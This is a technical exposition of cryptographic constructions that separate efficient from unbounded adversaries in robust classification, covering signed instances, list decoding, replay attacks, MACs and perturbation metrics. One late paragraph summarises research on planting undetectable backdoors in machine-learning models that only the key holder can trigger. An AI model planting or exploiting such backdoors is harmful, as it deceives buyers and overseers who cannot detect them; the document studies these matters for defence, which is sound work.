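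The corollary requires an existing robust-hard task. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) construct one of roughly the required kind in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. Their task uses a pseudorandom function F_k, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits without the secret key k. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. The key is the same for all examples, and the learner never sees it.

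Drawing an example starts with a coin toss for the label y and a random string u. The masked label z is F_k(u) if y = 0 and the opposite bit if y = 1. A code C then encodes u and z together as m bits, which can still be decoded after up to an eighth of them are changed. The example is the pair (y, C(u, z)).

Anyone can classify these instances perfectly by reading the first bit, but an attacker can set that bit to 0 with at most one flip. A classifier must then rely on u and z, and without k the mask looks random, so it can do no better than guess. A classifier that has k can decode u and z, compute F_k(u) and recover y. This classifier is efficient and withstands m/8 flips from any attacker, but no efficient learner can find it from examples.

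Without signatures, even an efficient attacker reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. With signatures, the rule "check the signature, then read the first bit" has a computational risk of 0, up to a negligible term, and a learner can output it without any training data. An unbounded attacker defeats that rule with 1 + ℓ bit flips. If m/8 is at least 1 + ℓ, the classifier that uses k still withstands that many flips, so the signed task has a robust true labeling and a separation between efficient and unbounded attackers for every classifier that efficient learners can produce.

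Tasks like this may be rare outside cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues prove that a task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, would yield one-way functions, and they would be very surprised if natural image tasks yielded them. Their optimistic reading is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, some efficient algorithm can find it, even if that algorithm is still undiscovered. If so, Corollary 9 would apply to few natural tasks. Theorem 8 would be unaffected because it holds for any Q.

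### Risk near 1 or near 1/2

Degwekar and colleagues prove less than the definition of robust-hard requires. The definition requires a risk of at least 1 − negl(n), meaning that the attacker nearly always wins. They prove that accuracy under attack is at most 1/2 + negl(n), so the attacker wins about half the time.

A task with two labels cannot give every learner a risk near 1. A learner can ignore its training data, pick one label at random and return a classifier that always outputs it. No perturbation changes the output, so the attacker succeeds only when the label was already wrong. With k labels, this learner has a risk of 1 − 1/k, which is 1/2 for k = 2. A task can therefore meet the definition only if 1/k is negligible, so the number of labels must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

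Garg and colleagues credit the existence of robust-hard tasks to Degwekar and colleagues and to *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, though the latter covers only learners in the statistical query model. For the two-label task above, the corollary shows that every efficient learner has an information-theoretic risk of at least 1/2 − negl(n), because the self-signing argument carries over whatever bound holds for Q. This still separates the two kinds of risk, since the rule that reads the first bit after checking the signature has a computational risk of about 0.

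In another respect, Degwekar and colleagues prove more than the definition requires. Their attacker runs in polynomial time and makes the same change regardless of the classifier, whereas the definition allows the attacker to be computationally unbounded and to tailor each change to the classifier.

A small change to their task raises the classifier's error under attack to the full 1 − negl(n). The label y becomes a random string of t bits instead of a single bit, F_k outputs t bits, and masking y flips its bits wherever F_k(u) has a 1. The attacker overwrites the exposed copy of y with zeros, which takes at most t flips. An efficiently learned classifier that always gives a label is then right with probability at most 2^(−t) + negl(n). For t = (log₂ n)², this bound is negligible, and t still grows more slowly than n.

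If the classifier may also output ⋆, the attacker must choose the replacement based on the classifier. For any codeword, at most one value of y can be safe from every replacement, because if two were safe, the attacker could swap one for the other and get a wrong label. Without k, an efficient learner can make the safe value the true one at most a negligible fraction of the time.

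## Proof by construction: classifiers that must always give a label

Both constructions so far depend on the rejection symbol ⋆, but some classifiers cannot reject an input. Garg and colleagues give the example of one that reads traffic signs in real time and must output a label even when the image looks suspicious.

If the classifier cannot output ⋆, the one-bit task gives no protection. An efficient attacker can overwrite b and its signature with random bits, which takes at most ℓ + 1 flips. Nothing left in the instance depends on b, so the classifier is wrong half the time. A task without rejection must therefore keep the signed information readable after the attack.

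### A label that records whether a signature is valid

In Construction 13 of their 2020 paper, Garg and colleagues label each example by whether its signature is valid, and store so many copies of the signature that an attacker cannot spoil them all. The construction uses ℓ-bit signatures and an error-correcting code with n-bit codewords and error rate er. The following procedure draws one example.

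1. Draw a message x and a label y from a distribution in which y is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Run key generation to obtain a new pair of keys (vk, sk).
3. If y = 1, compute σ = Sign(sk, x). If y = 0, pick σ at random from the ℓ-bit strings that are not valid signatures on x.
4. Encode x and vk as [x] and [vk]. Output the instance ([x], σ, …, σ, [vk]), which contains n copies of σ, with the label y.

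The classifier decodes x and vk, then runs Verify on each of the n copies. It outputs 1 if at least one copy passes and 0 if none does. It is always right on unaltered instances.

This time the message x needs an error-correcting code. If the instance contained x without one, an attacker could invalidate all n signatures by flipping a single bit of x.

This construction cannot be added to an existing task, unlike the one in the previous section, where the signer did not need to know what an image showed. The signer now signs only the messages labeled 1, so the task is to tell authenticated messages from unauthenticated ones. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation as the drawback of not letting the classifier reject inputs.

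### Why attackers can flip only the label 0

This classifier has negligible computational risk at a budget of er·n flips, but its information-theoretic risk is at least 1/2 at a budget of only ℓ flips (Theorem 14).

If an instance is labeled 1, an attacker with er·n flips cannot stop the decoder from recovering x and vk, so the attacker can win only by invalidating every copy of the signature. This takes at least one flip for each of the n copies, and er·n is less than n, so at least one copy survives and passes verification. This part of the proof relies only on counting flips, so it also holds for unbounded attackers.

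On an instance labeled 0, the attacker needs to turn only one of the n copies into a valid signature on x. An efficient attacker that did this would have forged a signature, and the proof again builds a forger from the attacker. The forger receives a verification key vk and proceeds as follows.

1. It draws examples (x, y) until it gets one with y = 0, and picks a random string σ.
2. It assembles the instance ([x], σ, …, σ, [vk]) and runs the attacker on it.
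3. It checks all n signature strings in the attacker's output and submits any that is valid for x.

The forger succeeds whenever the attacker wins on an instance labeled 0, so unforgeability makes the probability of such a win negligible. The forger doesn't need a genuine signature under vk, because an instance labeled 0 doesn't contain one. The signature scheme therefore has to resist only attackers who have seen just the verification key, a weaker requirement than in the earlier constructions.

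An unbounded attacker can search all ℓ-bit strings for a valid signature on x and write it over the first copy. This changes at most ℓ bits, and the classifier then outputs 1. The attack works on every instance labeled 0 and on no instance labeled 1, so the information-theoretic risk is exactly 1/2 for any budget between ℓ and er·n.

The imbalance arises because the classifier answers 1 if even one copy is valid, and 0 only if all n copies fail. Garg and colleagues comment that a risk of 1/2 makes the classifier's decisions meaningless, since a coin toss has the same risk. Under this attack the classifier outputs 1 on every instance, so its answer carries no information about the label.

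### A majority vote defeats both attackers

The theorem concerns a classifier that accepts any single valid copy. A second classifier avoids the weakness with a small change to that rule. It takes a majority vote among the n copies at each of the ℓ bit positions and runs Verify only on the resulting string.

To change the vote at one position, an attacker has to flip that bit in at least half of the copies, which takes n/2 flips. Micali, Peikert and colleagues note in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* that unique decoding of a binary code requires an error rate below 1/4, unless the codewords are exponentially longer than the messages. So the attacker's budget er·n is less than n/4, and the vote returns the original σ exactly. The decoder returns the original x and vk, and the classifier gives the right label on every instance.

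This argument holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. The second classifier has an information-theoretic risk of 0 at the full budget er·n, runs in polynomial time and needs no training data. Construction 13 therefore separates computationally bounded attackers from unbounded ones for one classifier, but not for the task.

With Ed25519 signatures, for example, ℓ is 512. Suppose the budget is 512 flips and the instance holds 1,025 copies of the signature. An unbounded attacker defeats the first classifier on every instance labeled 0 by rewriting one copy. The same attacker would need 513 flips to change even one bit of the majority string.

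Using fewer copies does not restore the separation. The first classifier needs more copies than the attacker has flips, because otherwise the attacker could corrupt every copy. With N copies and fewer than N flips, the attacker can change the majority vote at no more than one position, because changing two would take N flips. A classifier can handle this by also testing the ℓ strings that differ from the majority string in one bit. On an instance labeled 1, one of the tested strings is the genuine signature. On an instance labeled 0, all of them lie within two bits of a random string, and the chance that any is valid is negligible.

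Some versions of the task have a third robust classifier. The construction allows any distribution over x and y with balanced labels, so y may depend on x. If an efficient rule computes y from x, the third classifier can decode x, apply the rule and ignore the signatures.

Theorem 14, like Theorem 8 in the previous section, covers only one classifier. Finding a robust classifier for Theorem 8's signed images could be a hard research problem, but for Theorem 14's task a majority vote is enough. Theorem 14 is therefore weak evidence that limits on the attacker's computation are useful when the classifier cannot reject inputs.

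### Signed bits and list decoding

Majority voting works against every attacker, even an unbounded one, because the attack budget is too small to prevent exact recovery of the signature. Separating efficient attackers from unbounded ones on the whole task requires a larger budget, which lets an unbounded attacker make the instance ambiguous. The genuine signature must still survive any attack within that budget, because otherwise an efficient attacker could erase it. In their 2022 paper, Garg and colleagues meet both conditions with list decoding.

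A list decoder takes a damaged codeword and returns every message whose codeword lies within a chosen distance of it. Beyond the limit of unique decoding, the list may contain several messages, but it always includes the original. For a Reed–Solomon code of rate R, Guruswami and Sudan's 1998 algorithm finds the whole list in polynomial time for error rates up to 1 − √R, compared with a limit of (1 − R)/2 for unique decoding.

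| Code rate R | Limit of unique decoding | Limit of list decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 48% | 80% |
| 0.16 | 42% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0.36 | 32% | 40% |

These percentages count symbols, and the attacker's budget in this construction also counts changed symbols instead of flipped bits.

The task starts like the one-bit task, with a random bit b as the label and a new key pair for each example. The difference is that the bit and its signature go into a single codeword. The instance is

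([vk], LEnc(b, Sign(sk, b))),

where LEnc encodes with a Reed–Solomon code of rate below 1/4, and [vk] uses a code strong enough for unique decoding at the attacker's full budget. (The task in the 2022 paper has further parts, which matter only for counting parameters.) The classifier works in three steps.

1. Decode [vk] to recover the verification key.
2. Run the list decoder on the second part to obtain a list of candidate pairs (b₁, σ₁), (b₂, σ₂) and so on.
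3. Run Verify on each pair and output the bit from a valid one. If several pairs are valid, choose any of them.

Let n be the number of symbols in the second codeword, and let the attacker's budget be (1 − √R)·n symbols. The genuine pair is then always on the list and always passes verification, so the classifier can err only if the list also contains a valid signature on 1 − b, which would be a forgery. A forger can look for one by building the instance from vk, b and σ, running the attacker on it, list-decoding the result and testing every pair. If the attacker is efficient, so is the forger, because the decoder is efficient and the list has only polynomially many entries. Efficient attackers therefore succeed with negligible probability, and the classifier never needs to output ⋆.

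Micali and colleagues had earlier combined signatures with list decoding in this way to correct errors from channels with limited computing power. *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World* (Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev) describes their method as a sieve. In Micali's scheme, the sender signs many messages with one key, so an old message with a valid signature could reappear on the list. The sender therefore adds a counter to each message so that the receiver can identify the newest. In the classification task, each key signs a single bit, so no counter is needed.

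### The midway attack

An unbounded attacker can put a second valid pair on the list. The attacker forges a signature on 1 − b and encodes the forged pair as a second codeword, then picks half of the n positions at random and copies the second codeword's symbols into them. This changes at most n/2 symbols, since the two codewords may already agree at some positions. With a code rate of 0.16, the budget is 60% of the symbols, so the attack stays within it.

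Half of the resulting string's symbols come from a codeword for 0 and the other half from a codeword for 1, with the positions chosen at random. If the attacker draws the forged signature from the same distribution as honest ones, as in the one-bit task, the string has the same distribution whether b was 0 or 1, so neither the string nor [vk] carries any information about b. Every classifier that must answer is therefore wrong with probability 1/2, whatever its size or running time, so the separation holds for the task and not just for one classifier.

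Requiring R < 1/4 makes 1 − √R greater than 1/2, so the budget covers the attack. Micali and colleagues prove a related limit for communication. If an unbounded channel can corrupt more than half the symbols, it can cause a wrong decoding with probability at least 1/2. This holds for any receiver that has only public information and keeps no record of earlier messages.

With Ed25519, for example, the bit and its signature take up 513 bits, which fit into 33 symbols of 16 bits. Encoding them as a codeword of 208 symbols gives a rate of about 0.16. The list decoder tolerates 125 changed symbols, while a unique decoder would tolerate 87. The midway attack needs to change at most 104 symbols. Protecting the 256-bit key against 125 changed symbols takes another 266 symbols, so the whole instance has 474 symbols, or 7,584 bits. An efficient attacker who changes 125 symbols still has to forge an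 Ed25519 signature to cause an error.

This separation would disappear if the classifier could reject. Suppose it outputs ⋆ whenever the list contains valid signatures on both bits, and ⋆ counts as a loss for the attacker, as in the 2020 game. The genuine pair is always on the list, so any label the classifier gives is correct. It also never rejects an unaltered instance, because any two codewords differ in more than 60% of their symbols and the list then contains only the genuine pair. No attacker within the budget could beat this classifier. In the one-bit task, the classifier needs ⋆ to withstand efficient attackers. Unbounded attackers can win in this task because the 2022 definitions allow only the labels 0 and 1, which rules out ⋆.

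### Counting parameters

Garg and colleagues designed the list-decoding task to study whether a learner needs fewer parameters when its attackers are efficient. They could not answer this with the task above, because no model, however large, withstands unbounded attackers on it. They therefore added a second way to find b, which is robust against every attacker but requires a large model.

The addition uses a secret string P of α bits, which is the same for all examples. Each example also has a fresh random string v of the same length. The mask is the inner product ⟨v, P⟩, the sum modulo 2 of the bits of P at the positions where v has a 1. If P is 1011 and v is 0110, for instance, the mask is 0 + 1 = 1. The instance becomes

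([vk], LEnc(b, Sign(sk, b)), [b + ⟨v, P⟩], [v]),

where the addition is also modulo 2. The square brackets again stand for encodings that allow unique decoding at the attacker's full budget.

A model that stores P can ignore the signature. It decodes v and the masked bit, computes the mask from P and v, and subtracts it to get b. An attacker within the budget cannot change the result, because v and the masked bit always decode correctly. A learner can find P from training data, since each example gives one linear equation in the bits of P. Slightly more than α examples usually determine P, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations efficiently.

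A model that does not store P can still list-decode and verify, which is enough against efficient attackers. Theorem 28 in the 2022 paper states that a learner can output this classifier with no training data and no parameters. The paper defines a learner with at most 2^p possible outputs as having p bits of parameters. A learner that always returns the same program has one possible output and therefore no parameters, however long the program is.

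By contrast, Theorem 29 shows that against unbounded attackers, no learner whose models have at most α/2 bits of parameters can keep the error rate below 1/3, even with unlimited computing time and training data. The proof shows a stronger bound, with an error rate of at least 1/2 minus a negligible term.

### Why a short model cannot remove the mask

The midway attack removes all information about b from the signed part of the instance. The classifier can then recover b only from the masked bit, so it has to predict the mask. The instance contains v, but the classifier's only information about P comes from the model's parameters, which the proof of Theorem 29 denotes by Z.

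In the proof, P is uniformly random, and min-entropy measures how hard it is to guess. The min-entropy of a random string is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value, so P has a min-entropy of α. If Z has at most α/2 bits, knowing Z raises the chance of guessing P by a factor of at most 2^(α/2). Otherwise one could guess Z, use it to guess P, and succeed with probability greater than 2^(−α). So at least α/2 bits of min-entropy remain on average. Some values of Z may reveal more than the average, but with probability at least 1 − 2^(−α/4), at least α/4 bits remain.

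A single inner product is almost perfectly random when P is this hard to guess. Any two different candidates for P give the same mask for exactly half of all possible strings v. So if there are very many candidates and none is likely, they split almost evenly between mask 0 and mask 1 for nearly every v. By the leftover hash lemma, a standard tool in cryptography, if the min-entropy is at least 2·log₂(1/ε), the pair (v, ⟨v, P⟩) is within statistical distance ε of a uniformly random string. A classifier can then predict the mask with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

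Suppose P has a million bits and the model has 500,000. Except with probability 2^(−250,000), at least 250,000 bits of min-entropy remain, so ε is at most 2^(−125,000). Storing 500,000 bits therefore gives the learner practically no help in predicting the mask. For example, the learner could store half of P exactly, but a random v would still select about 250,000 positions from the other half. A single unknown bit among them makes the mask unpredictable.

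The theorem bounds the average error over all choices of P, so every learner with too few parameters fails on at least one string P. Such a learner can still do well on particular strings. For example, a learner that always returns a model with the string 000…0 built in has no parameters and succeeds if P is that string.

### Keeping the instances short

In this version v is as long as P, so each instance is longer than the large model, and the model could be large only because the inputs are. Garg and colleagues rule out this explanation by shortening v to n bits. They use a sampler, a fixed function that turns a short random seed u into a list of n positions in P. The mask becomes the inner product of v with the n bits of P at those positions, and the instance contains [u] and [v].

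The argument still works because the sampler preserves the proportion of min-entropy. If P has at least α/4 bits of min-entropy left given the model, then the n selected bits have more than n/5 bits of min-entropy for all but a negligible fraction of seeds, up to a negligible statistical error. The hash lemma then gives an ε of about 2^(−n/10), which is negligible. A model cannot store only the bits it will use, because each instance has a fresh seed that may select any part of P.

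An instance now takes about n·log λ bits, where λ is the security parameter, while α can be any larger polynomial. Garg and colleagues give the example of n = λ^0.1 and α = λ⁵, which makes α = n⁵⁰. The verification key and the signature must also fit in the instance, which is possible if their lengths are a small enough power of λ. The number of parameters needed against efficient attackers stays constant however large α becomes.

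The bound is on storage and implies little about how hard the task is to learn. Finding P takes only linear algebra, and P does not affect the label, since b is an independent coin toss. A large model withstands unbounded attackers here because it stores the long key needed to read a second copy of the label. Whether large neural networks get any of their robustness from something similar is a separate question, because photographs do not contain a deliberately masked copy of the label.

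## Who holds the keys

In the tasks so far, every example comes with its own key pair, and whoever draws the example discards the signing key. People rarely use signatures this way. A software company, for example, keeps one signing key for years and publishes the matching verification key. Garg and colleagues also used a single key pair in what they call an initial attempt at their construction, then switched to a fresh pair for each example. This choice determines what an attacker can achieve without forging a signature.

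### One key pair for the whole task

In the first attempt, the data source runs key generation once, keeps sk secret and publishes vk. To produce an example, it draws (x, y) from the existing task and outputs the instance (x, Sign(sk, x)) with the label y. The classifier has vk built in and otherwise works like hₙ.

Since the verification key vk is not part of the instance, the task needs no error-correcting code, and an attacker cannot alter the key or substitute their own, however many bits they may flip. With an Ed25519 signature, a 28-by-28 digit takes 784 + 512 = 1,296 bits instead of 18,576.

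Garg and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning this version. One is that the learner needs vk, because building the classifier without it is computationally hard, but in the standard definition of a learning problem the learner gets only samples. If extra information were allowed, the learner could also be given a finished robust classifier and would have nothing to learn.

The source can easily meet this objection by attaching a plain copy of vk to every instance. The learner reads vk from a training example, which no attacker has touched, and stores it in the classifier. At test time the classifier uses the stored key and ignores the attached copy, so an attacker gains nothing by changing that copy.

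The other reason, which is harder to get around, is that only the source can draw examples, because drawing one requires sk. The challenger in the security game has to draw examples, so someone who claims to have broken the classifier cannot demonstrate it without the source's help.

If the key is fixed, the proof of robustness also needs a stronger signature scheme. Garg and colleagues need only one-time unforgeability because they use fresh keys. When the key stays the same, the forger in the proof has to ask the signer for every further example that the attacker requests, so the scheme must remain secure after many signatures.

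Leslie Lamport's one-time signature scheme from the 1970s is secure in the one-bit task with fresh keys but not with a fixed key. To sign one bit, the signer picks two random strings, s₀ and s₁, and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁) as the verification key, where f is a one-way function. The signature on 0 is s₀ and the signature on 1 is s₁. Someone who has seen only s₀ must invert f to sign a 1. Once the signer has signed both bits, both strings are public and anyone can sign.

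A further difficulty is that the definition of computational risk covers every attacker of polynomial size. If the distribution has one fixed signing key, some attacker of that size has the key built in and wins without any search. The definition includes this attacker even if no one knows how to construct it. The challenger can prevent this by generating the key pair at the start of the game, so that the attacker's design cannot depend on it. Fresh keys have the same effect without changing the game, because the challenger generates the test example's keys during the game.

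### Replay

Suppose the game includes that change, and the source signs single bits with one Ed25519 key. Signing is deterministic, so the task has only two instances, (0, σ₀) and (1, σ₁). Because the game lets the attacker draw further examples, an attacker who receives (0, σ₀) can keep drawing until (1, σ₁) appears, then submit that. This takes two draws on average, and twenty are enough in all but about one game in a million. The submission differs from the original in at most 513 bits, and the classifier outputs 1 because the signature is genuine.

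This is a replay attack, and unforgeability gives no protection against it, because the key's owner did sign a 1.

Other classifiers do no better, because the replayed instance is an ordinary instance with the other label, just like the forged one in the fresh-key version. The attacker only has to copy an old example, whereas forging an instance in the fresh-key version took an exhaustive search. The classifier that checks signatures now has a computational risk of 1, the same as its information-theoretic risk, so there is no longer a gap between the two.

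When they describe the initial attempt, Garg and colleagues treat every valid pair (x′, σ′) with x′ ≠ x as a forgery. This is correct only if the attacker has never seen x′ signed. The argument would work if the attacker had no other signed examples, but a real attacker needs only one old signed instance with the other label, and anyone with access to the training set has many.

A better remedy is to use messages that lie far apart. Let p be the probability that two independently drawn messages are different but within the budget of each other. An attacker who draws q examples finds one to replay with probability at most q·p. If h has ordinary risk α, then

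Pr[attacker wins] ≤ α + q·p + Pr[the attacker's output contains a forgery].

In the one-bit task, p is 1/2. Suppose instead that x is a string of 2,000 random bits whose first bit is the label. Two such strings usually differ in about 1,000 positions, and the probability that they differ in 513 or fewer is below 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Even an attacker with 10³⁰ signed examples has practically no chance of finding one close enough to replay.

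An unbounded attacker can still change the first bit and sign the new string with at most 513 flips, which defeats every accurate classifier, as in the one-bit task. A fixed key therefore gives a separation for the whole task when the messages are long and random.

The signed digits are less safe. Suppose each digit has about 100 black pixels, so that two digits differ in at most about 200. Replacing one Ed25519 signature with another takes around 256 flips. An attacker could swap one signed digit for another with about 456 flips, which is within the budget of 532 from the earlier example. An attacker with many signed digits could use fewer flips by choosing a 9 that closely resembles the 4 to be replaced. Large photographs of different scenes are much safer because they usually differ in far more than a few hundred bits, but two consecutive frames from the same camera may not differ that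 much.

If messages are short or similar, the source can keep them apart by drawing a random 256-bit serial number s, signing the pair (s, b), and outputting ([s], b, Sign(sk, (s, b))), where [s] is an error-correcting encoding of s. An attacker within the budget cannot change the decoded serial number, and the source has never signed that number together with 1 − b. A plain counter like the one in Micali and colleagues' scheme would not be enough, because the attacker could copy an old number along with its signature, and a fixed classifier doesn't remember which numbers it has seen. The encoded serial number needs the same 16,672 bits as the encoded key in the earlier Ed25519 example.

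### A fresh key pair for every example

In Garg and colleagues' final construction, the verification key serves the same purpose as the serial number. A signature from another example is valid only under that example's key, so an attacker who replays the signature must also replace the key. The error-correcting code prevents the attacker from doing this within the budget.

Fresh keys also remove both of the original objections, since each instance carries its own vk and anyone can draw examples.

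The drawback is that a valid signature no longer shows where an instance came from. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign any message and assemble an instance that passes every check. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and only the limit on flips stops an attacker from substituting a key in this way.

In the digit example, the attack becomes possible at about 3,800 flips, and from there the attacker can sign any altered image that fools the model. A fixed key limits the damage. Unless they can forge a signature, even an attacker who can rewrite the whole instance can only submit images that the source has signed, so they can substitute one genuine image for another but cannot make the classifier accept an altered one.

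The security of the fresh-key version therefore depends entirely on the perturbation budget, a questionable assumption for digital files. Someone who can change 500 bits of a file in transit can usually change 4,000 just as easily. A limit on bit flips is more plausible when something physical restricts the attacker, such as access to only part of a storage device.

Ordinary signature practice avoids the problem by tying each key to an owner. Under NIST's standard, the verifier uses the public key of the claimed signatory. In *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, a companion NIST publication, Barker writes that a valid signature also requires the verifier to have assurance that the scheme's parameters and the public key are valid, that the key's owner has the private key, and that the owner is who they claim to be. A classifier in the fresh-key task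 can check the form of the key, and a valid signature is evidence that someone had the private key, but the classifier cannot establish who that was.

A source could supply the missing identity by signing each fresh vk with a long-term key, as a certificate authority does for a website's key. The classifier would then need the long-term verification key, and outsiders could no longer draw examples, so both original objections would apply again.

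Garg and colleagues wanted to find a task that fits the standard definition of learning, so fresh keys were a reasonable choice. A fixed key is better for protecting a classifier in use, even though someone may steal it.

### A secret shared by source and classifier

A message authentication code, or MAC, uses one secret key k instead of a key pair. The source computes a tag t = Tag(k, x) and attaches it to x. The classifier also holds k, so it can recompute the tag and compare it with the attached one. Tags can be shorter than signatures. A common length is 128 bits, which would make a tagged digit 784 + 128 = 912 bits long.

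Against an attacker who can query the classifier but not look inside it, a MAC works about as well as a signature under a fixed key. Without the key k, the attacker cannot compute a valid tag for a new image and can test only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible tags per query. The attacker can still replay valid tags, as with any fixed key.

The protection disappears if the attacker can read the classifier, because checking a tag and creating one are the same computation. In the digit example, an attacker who has the key k makes the 20 flips that fool the model, then computes the correct tag for the altered image. Writing it over the old tag changes about 64 more bits. If the right pixels are easy to find, the attack is efficient and raises the error rate from 2% to 90%.

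With signatures, reading the classifier reveals at most vk, which lets the attacker check signatures but not produce them.

The table gives the approximate number of flips an efficient attacker needs to defeat the signed digits without forging a signature or guessing a tag. It uses the assumptions above, and the replay entries are for two digits that share no black pixels.

| Keys | Instance length (bits) | Attacker can only query | Attacker can read the classifier |
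|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key pair | 1,296 | 456 (replay) | 456 (replay) |
| Fresh key pair per example | 18,576 | 3,800 (own key) | 3,800 (own key) |
| Shared secret | 912 | 264 (replay) | 84 (new tag) |

Giving each classifier its own secret would limit the damage from one leak, but the source would then have to attach a separate tag for each classifier. With 1,000 cars and 128-bit tags, that adds 128,000 bits to each image, whereas a single 512-bit signature works for any number of cars.

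Several proposed defenses put a secret in the classifier without requiring the source to sign or tag anything. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, shuffle the pixels of each image with a secret permutation (the key) before a neural network classifies it. Their attacker knows the system's design and training data and can see its answers, but does not have the key. They report that the defense held up against two well-known attacks on small images of digits and clothing.

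Unlike signatures, this works on ordinary photographs from any source. But the evidence for it is experimental, and there is no proof that a successful attack would yield a solution to a hard problem. Taran and colleagues also exclude attackers who can read the classifier. They acknowledge that anyone who saw the shuffled image could easily discover the key, and they rely on protected servers or special chips to prevent this. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) likewise assumes that the attacker never obtains the key, and replacing the key requires retraining the model.

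Convention determines how much a defender may keep secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography under which the attacker knows everything about a system except its key. They accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to a network's output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

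A MAC key passes both tests. The defender can generate a new one at once, although the source then has to retag any old data that it still wants the classifier to accept, and queries reveal nothing useful about the key. But the second test covers only queries, and someone who owns a phone or car containing the classifier may be able to read the key directly from the device. "White-box" can therefore refer to an attacker who knows everything except a small secret, as Carlini and colleagues allow, or to one who also knows the secret. A MAC withstands only the first kind of attacker, whereas a classifier that checks signatures contains no secret for the second kind to read.

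### A key held by the model's supplier

The company that trains a model may also hold a key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows under standard cryptographic assumptions that a classifier can have, near every input, an adversarial example that only the key holder can find. No efficient test can tell this classifier from a robust one, so a buyer cannot certify robustness by testing the finished model. The paper suggests having the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly, but notes that this is much harder to arrange when the buyer relies on the supplier's expertise as well as its computers.

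## How perturbation and success are measured

Most of the results so far measure perturbation by the number of bits the attacker flips, treat ⋆ as a loss for the attacker, and compare the classifier's answer with the original label. Researchers also use other conventions, and under some of them the gap between efficient and unbounded attackers disappears.

### Limiting the change to each coordinate

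Garg and colleagues use Hamming distance by default and note that their definitions can be adapted to any other metric. Adapting the constructions would take more work, because they rely on a short signature taking far fewer bit flips to replace than a long encoded key.

Much of the research on images instead lets the attacker change every number in the image, each by at most ε. This limit uses the ℓ∞ metric, in which the distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. Under this metric, a long codeword is no harder to overwrite than a short one, because the attacker can change all of it at once.

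If each bit of a signed instance is stored as the number 0 or 1, and the classifier rounds each number to the nearer of the two, then no limit ε on the change to each number stops an efficient attacker while letting an unbounded one succeed. When ε is below 1/2, rounding undoes every change, so even an unbounded attacker fails. When ε is above 1/2, an efficient attacker can rewrite the whole instance, including the encoded key, and sign a different image with their own key.

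The designer can restore the gap by storing the signature with smaller values than the key. Each signature bit becomes −a or +a, and each key bit becomes −A or +A, where A > 2a. The classifier reads each bit from the sign of its coordinate. The perturbation budget ε satisfies 2a ≤ ε < A.

- No change within the budget can reverse the sign of a key coordinate, so the classifier always recovers vk, without an error-correcting code.
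- Turning −a into +a takes a change of 2a, so the attacker can replace any signature with any other.

An efficient attacker still has to forge a signature to make the classifier accept an altered image, so the earlier proof still applies and the computational risk of hₙ is at most α plus a negligible term. An unbounded attacker finds an x′ that h misclassifies, with every pixel within ε of the original, and replaces the old signature with a valid one for x′. The information-theoretic risk of hₙ at ε therefore equals that of h at ε. Replacing the signature used up ℓ of the allowed flips in Hamming distance, but here it doesn't reduce how much the image can change, because each coordinate has its own limit.

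For example, suppose a grayscale image has 784 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255, and ε is 8. The designer adds 512 coordinates for an Ed25519 signature, which encode 0 and 1 as 124 and 132, and 256 coordinates for the key, which encode them as 0 and 255. An unbounded attacker can rewrite the signature with changes of 8 levels, but an efficient attacker cannot alter the key even with changes of 127 levels. The instance has 1,552 coordinates, compared with 18,576 bits in the Hamming version.

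The one-bit task also carries over if the designer stores b at amplitude a. The unbounded attacker can then make any instance look exactly like a genuine one with the other label, so every classifier fails, as before.

That gap vanishes if the designer stores the signature at amplitude A, as with the key. The classifier then reads both vk and σ correctly whatever the attacker does, so it can ignore the stored b and test which of the two bits σ signs. A signature is almost never valid on both bits, because otherwise an efficient attacker could forge by flipping b and keeping σ. The classifier therefore recovers b against every attacker, and both risks are negligible. Garg and colleagues also mention an attacker who can modify only a certain part of the image. The gap vanishes for this attacker too if the signature lies outside that part.

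Long messages are an exception because Ed25519 hashes the message before signing, so a single signature is valid for many messages. A random message passes with probability of about 2⁻²⁵². Up to 17⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁹⁶⁵, lie within 8 levels of a given 784-pixel image. If even a tiny fraction of them fool h, the unchanged signature is probably valid for some of the images that do. Finding such an image would take a computationally unbounded search, so hₙ can have a gap even when the attacker can't change the signature.

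Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, falls between the two metrics. Replacing an ℓ-bit signature moves the input by at most 2a√ℓ, and also making a change of size b to the image brings the total to at most √(b² + 4a²ℓ). With a = 4 and ℓ = 512, replacing the signature could move the input by 181, more than the distance of about 128 needed to reverse one key bit in the example above. The designer would have to lower a to 1, which reduces the signature's maximum to 45, or protect the key with a code as well.

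In each metric, a separation that holds for every classifier on the one-bit task depends on a storage format that exposes the signature to perturbation but protects the key from it. The designer of a constructed task can choose such a format, but there is no reason to expect one in ordinary photographs.

### One flipped bit forces a rejection

Flipping one pixel of a signed black-and-white image takes no cryptographic skill, and it stops the signature-checking classifier from answering on practically every instance. The classifier outputs ⋆ because the old signature is almost never valid on the altered image. If it were often valid, flipping a pixel would be an easy way to forge signatures.

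In Garg and colleagues' game, an output of ⋆ counts as a loss for the attacker, even though it leaves the user of the classifier without an answer. The guarantee limits how often the attacker can cause a wrong label, but it does not protect availability. If ⋆ counted as a win for the attacker, the classifier's computational and information-theoretic risks would both be about 1 at a budget of a single flip, so there would be no gap between them.

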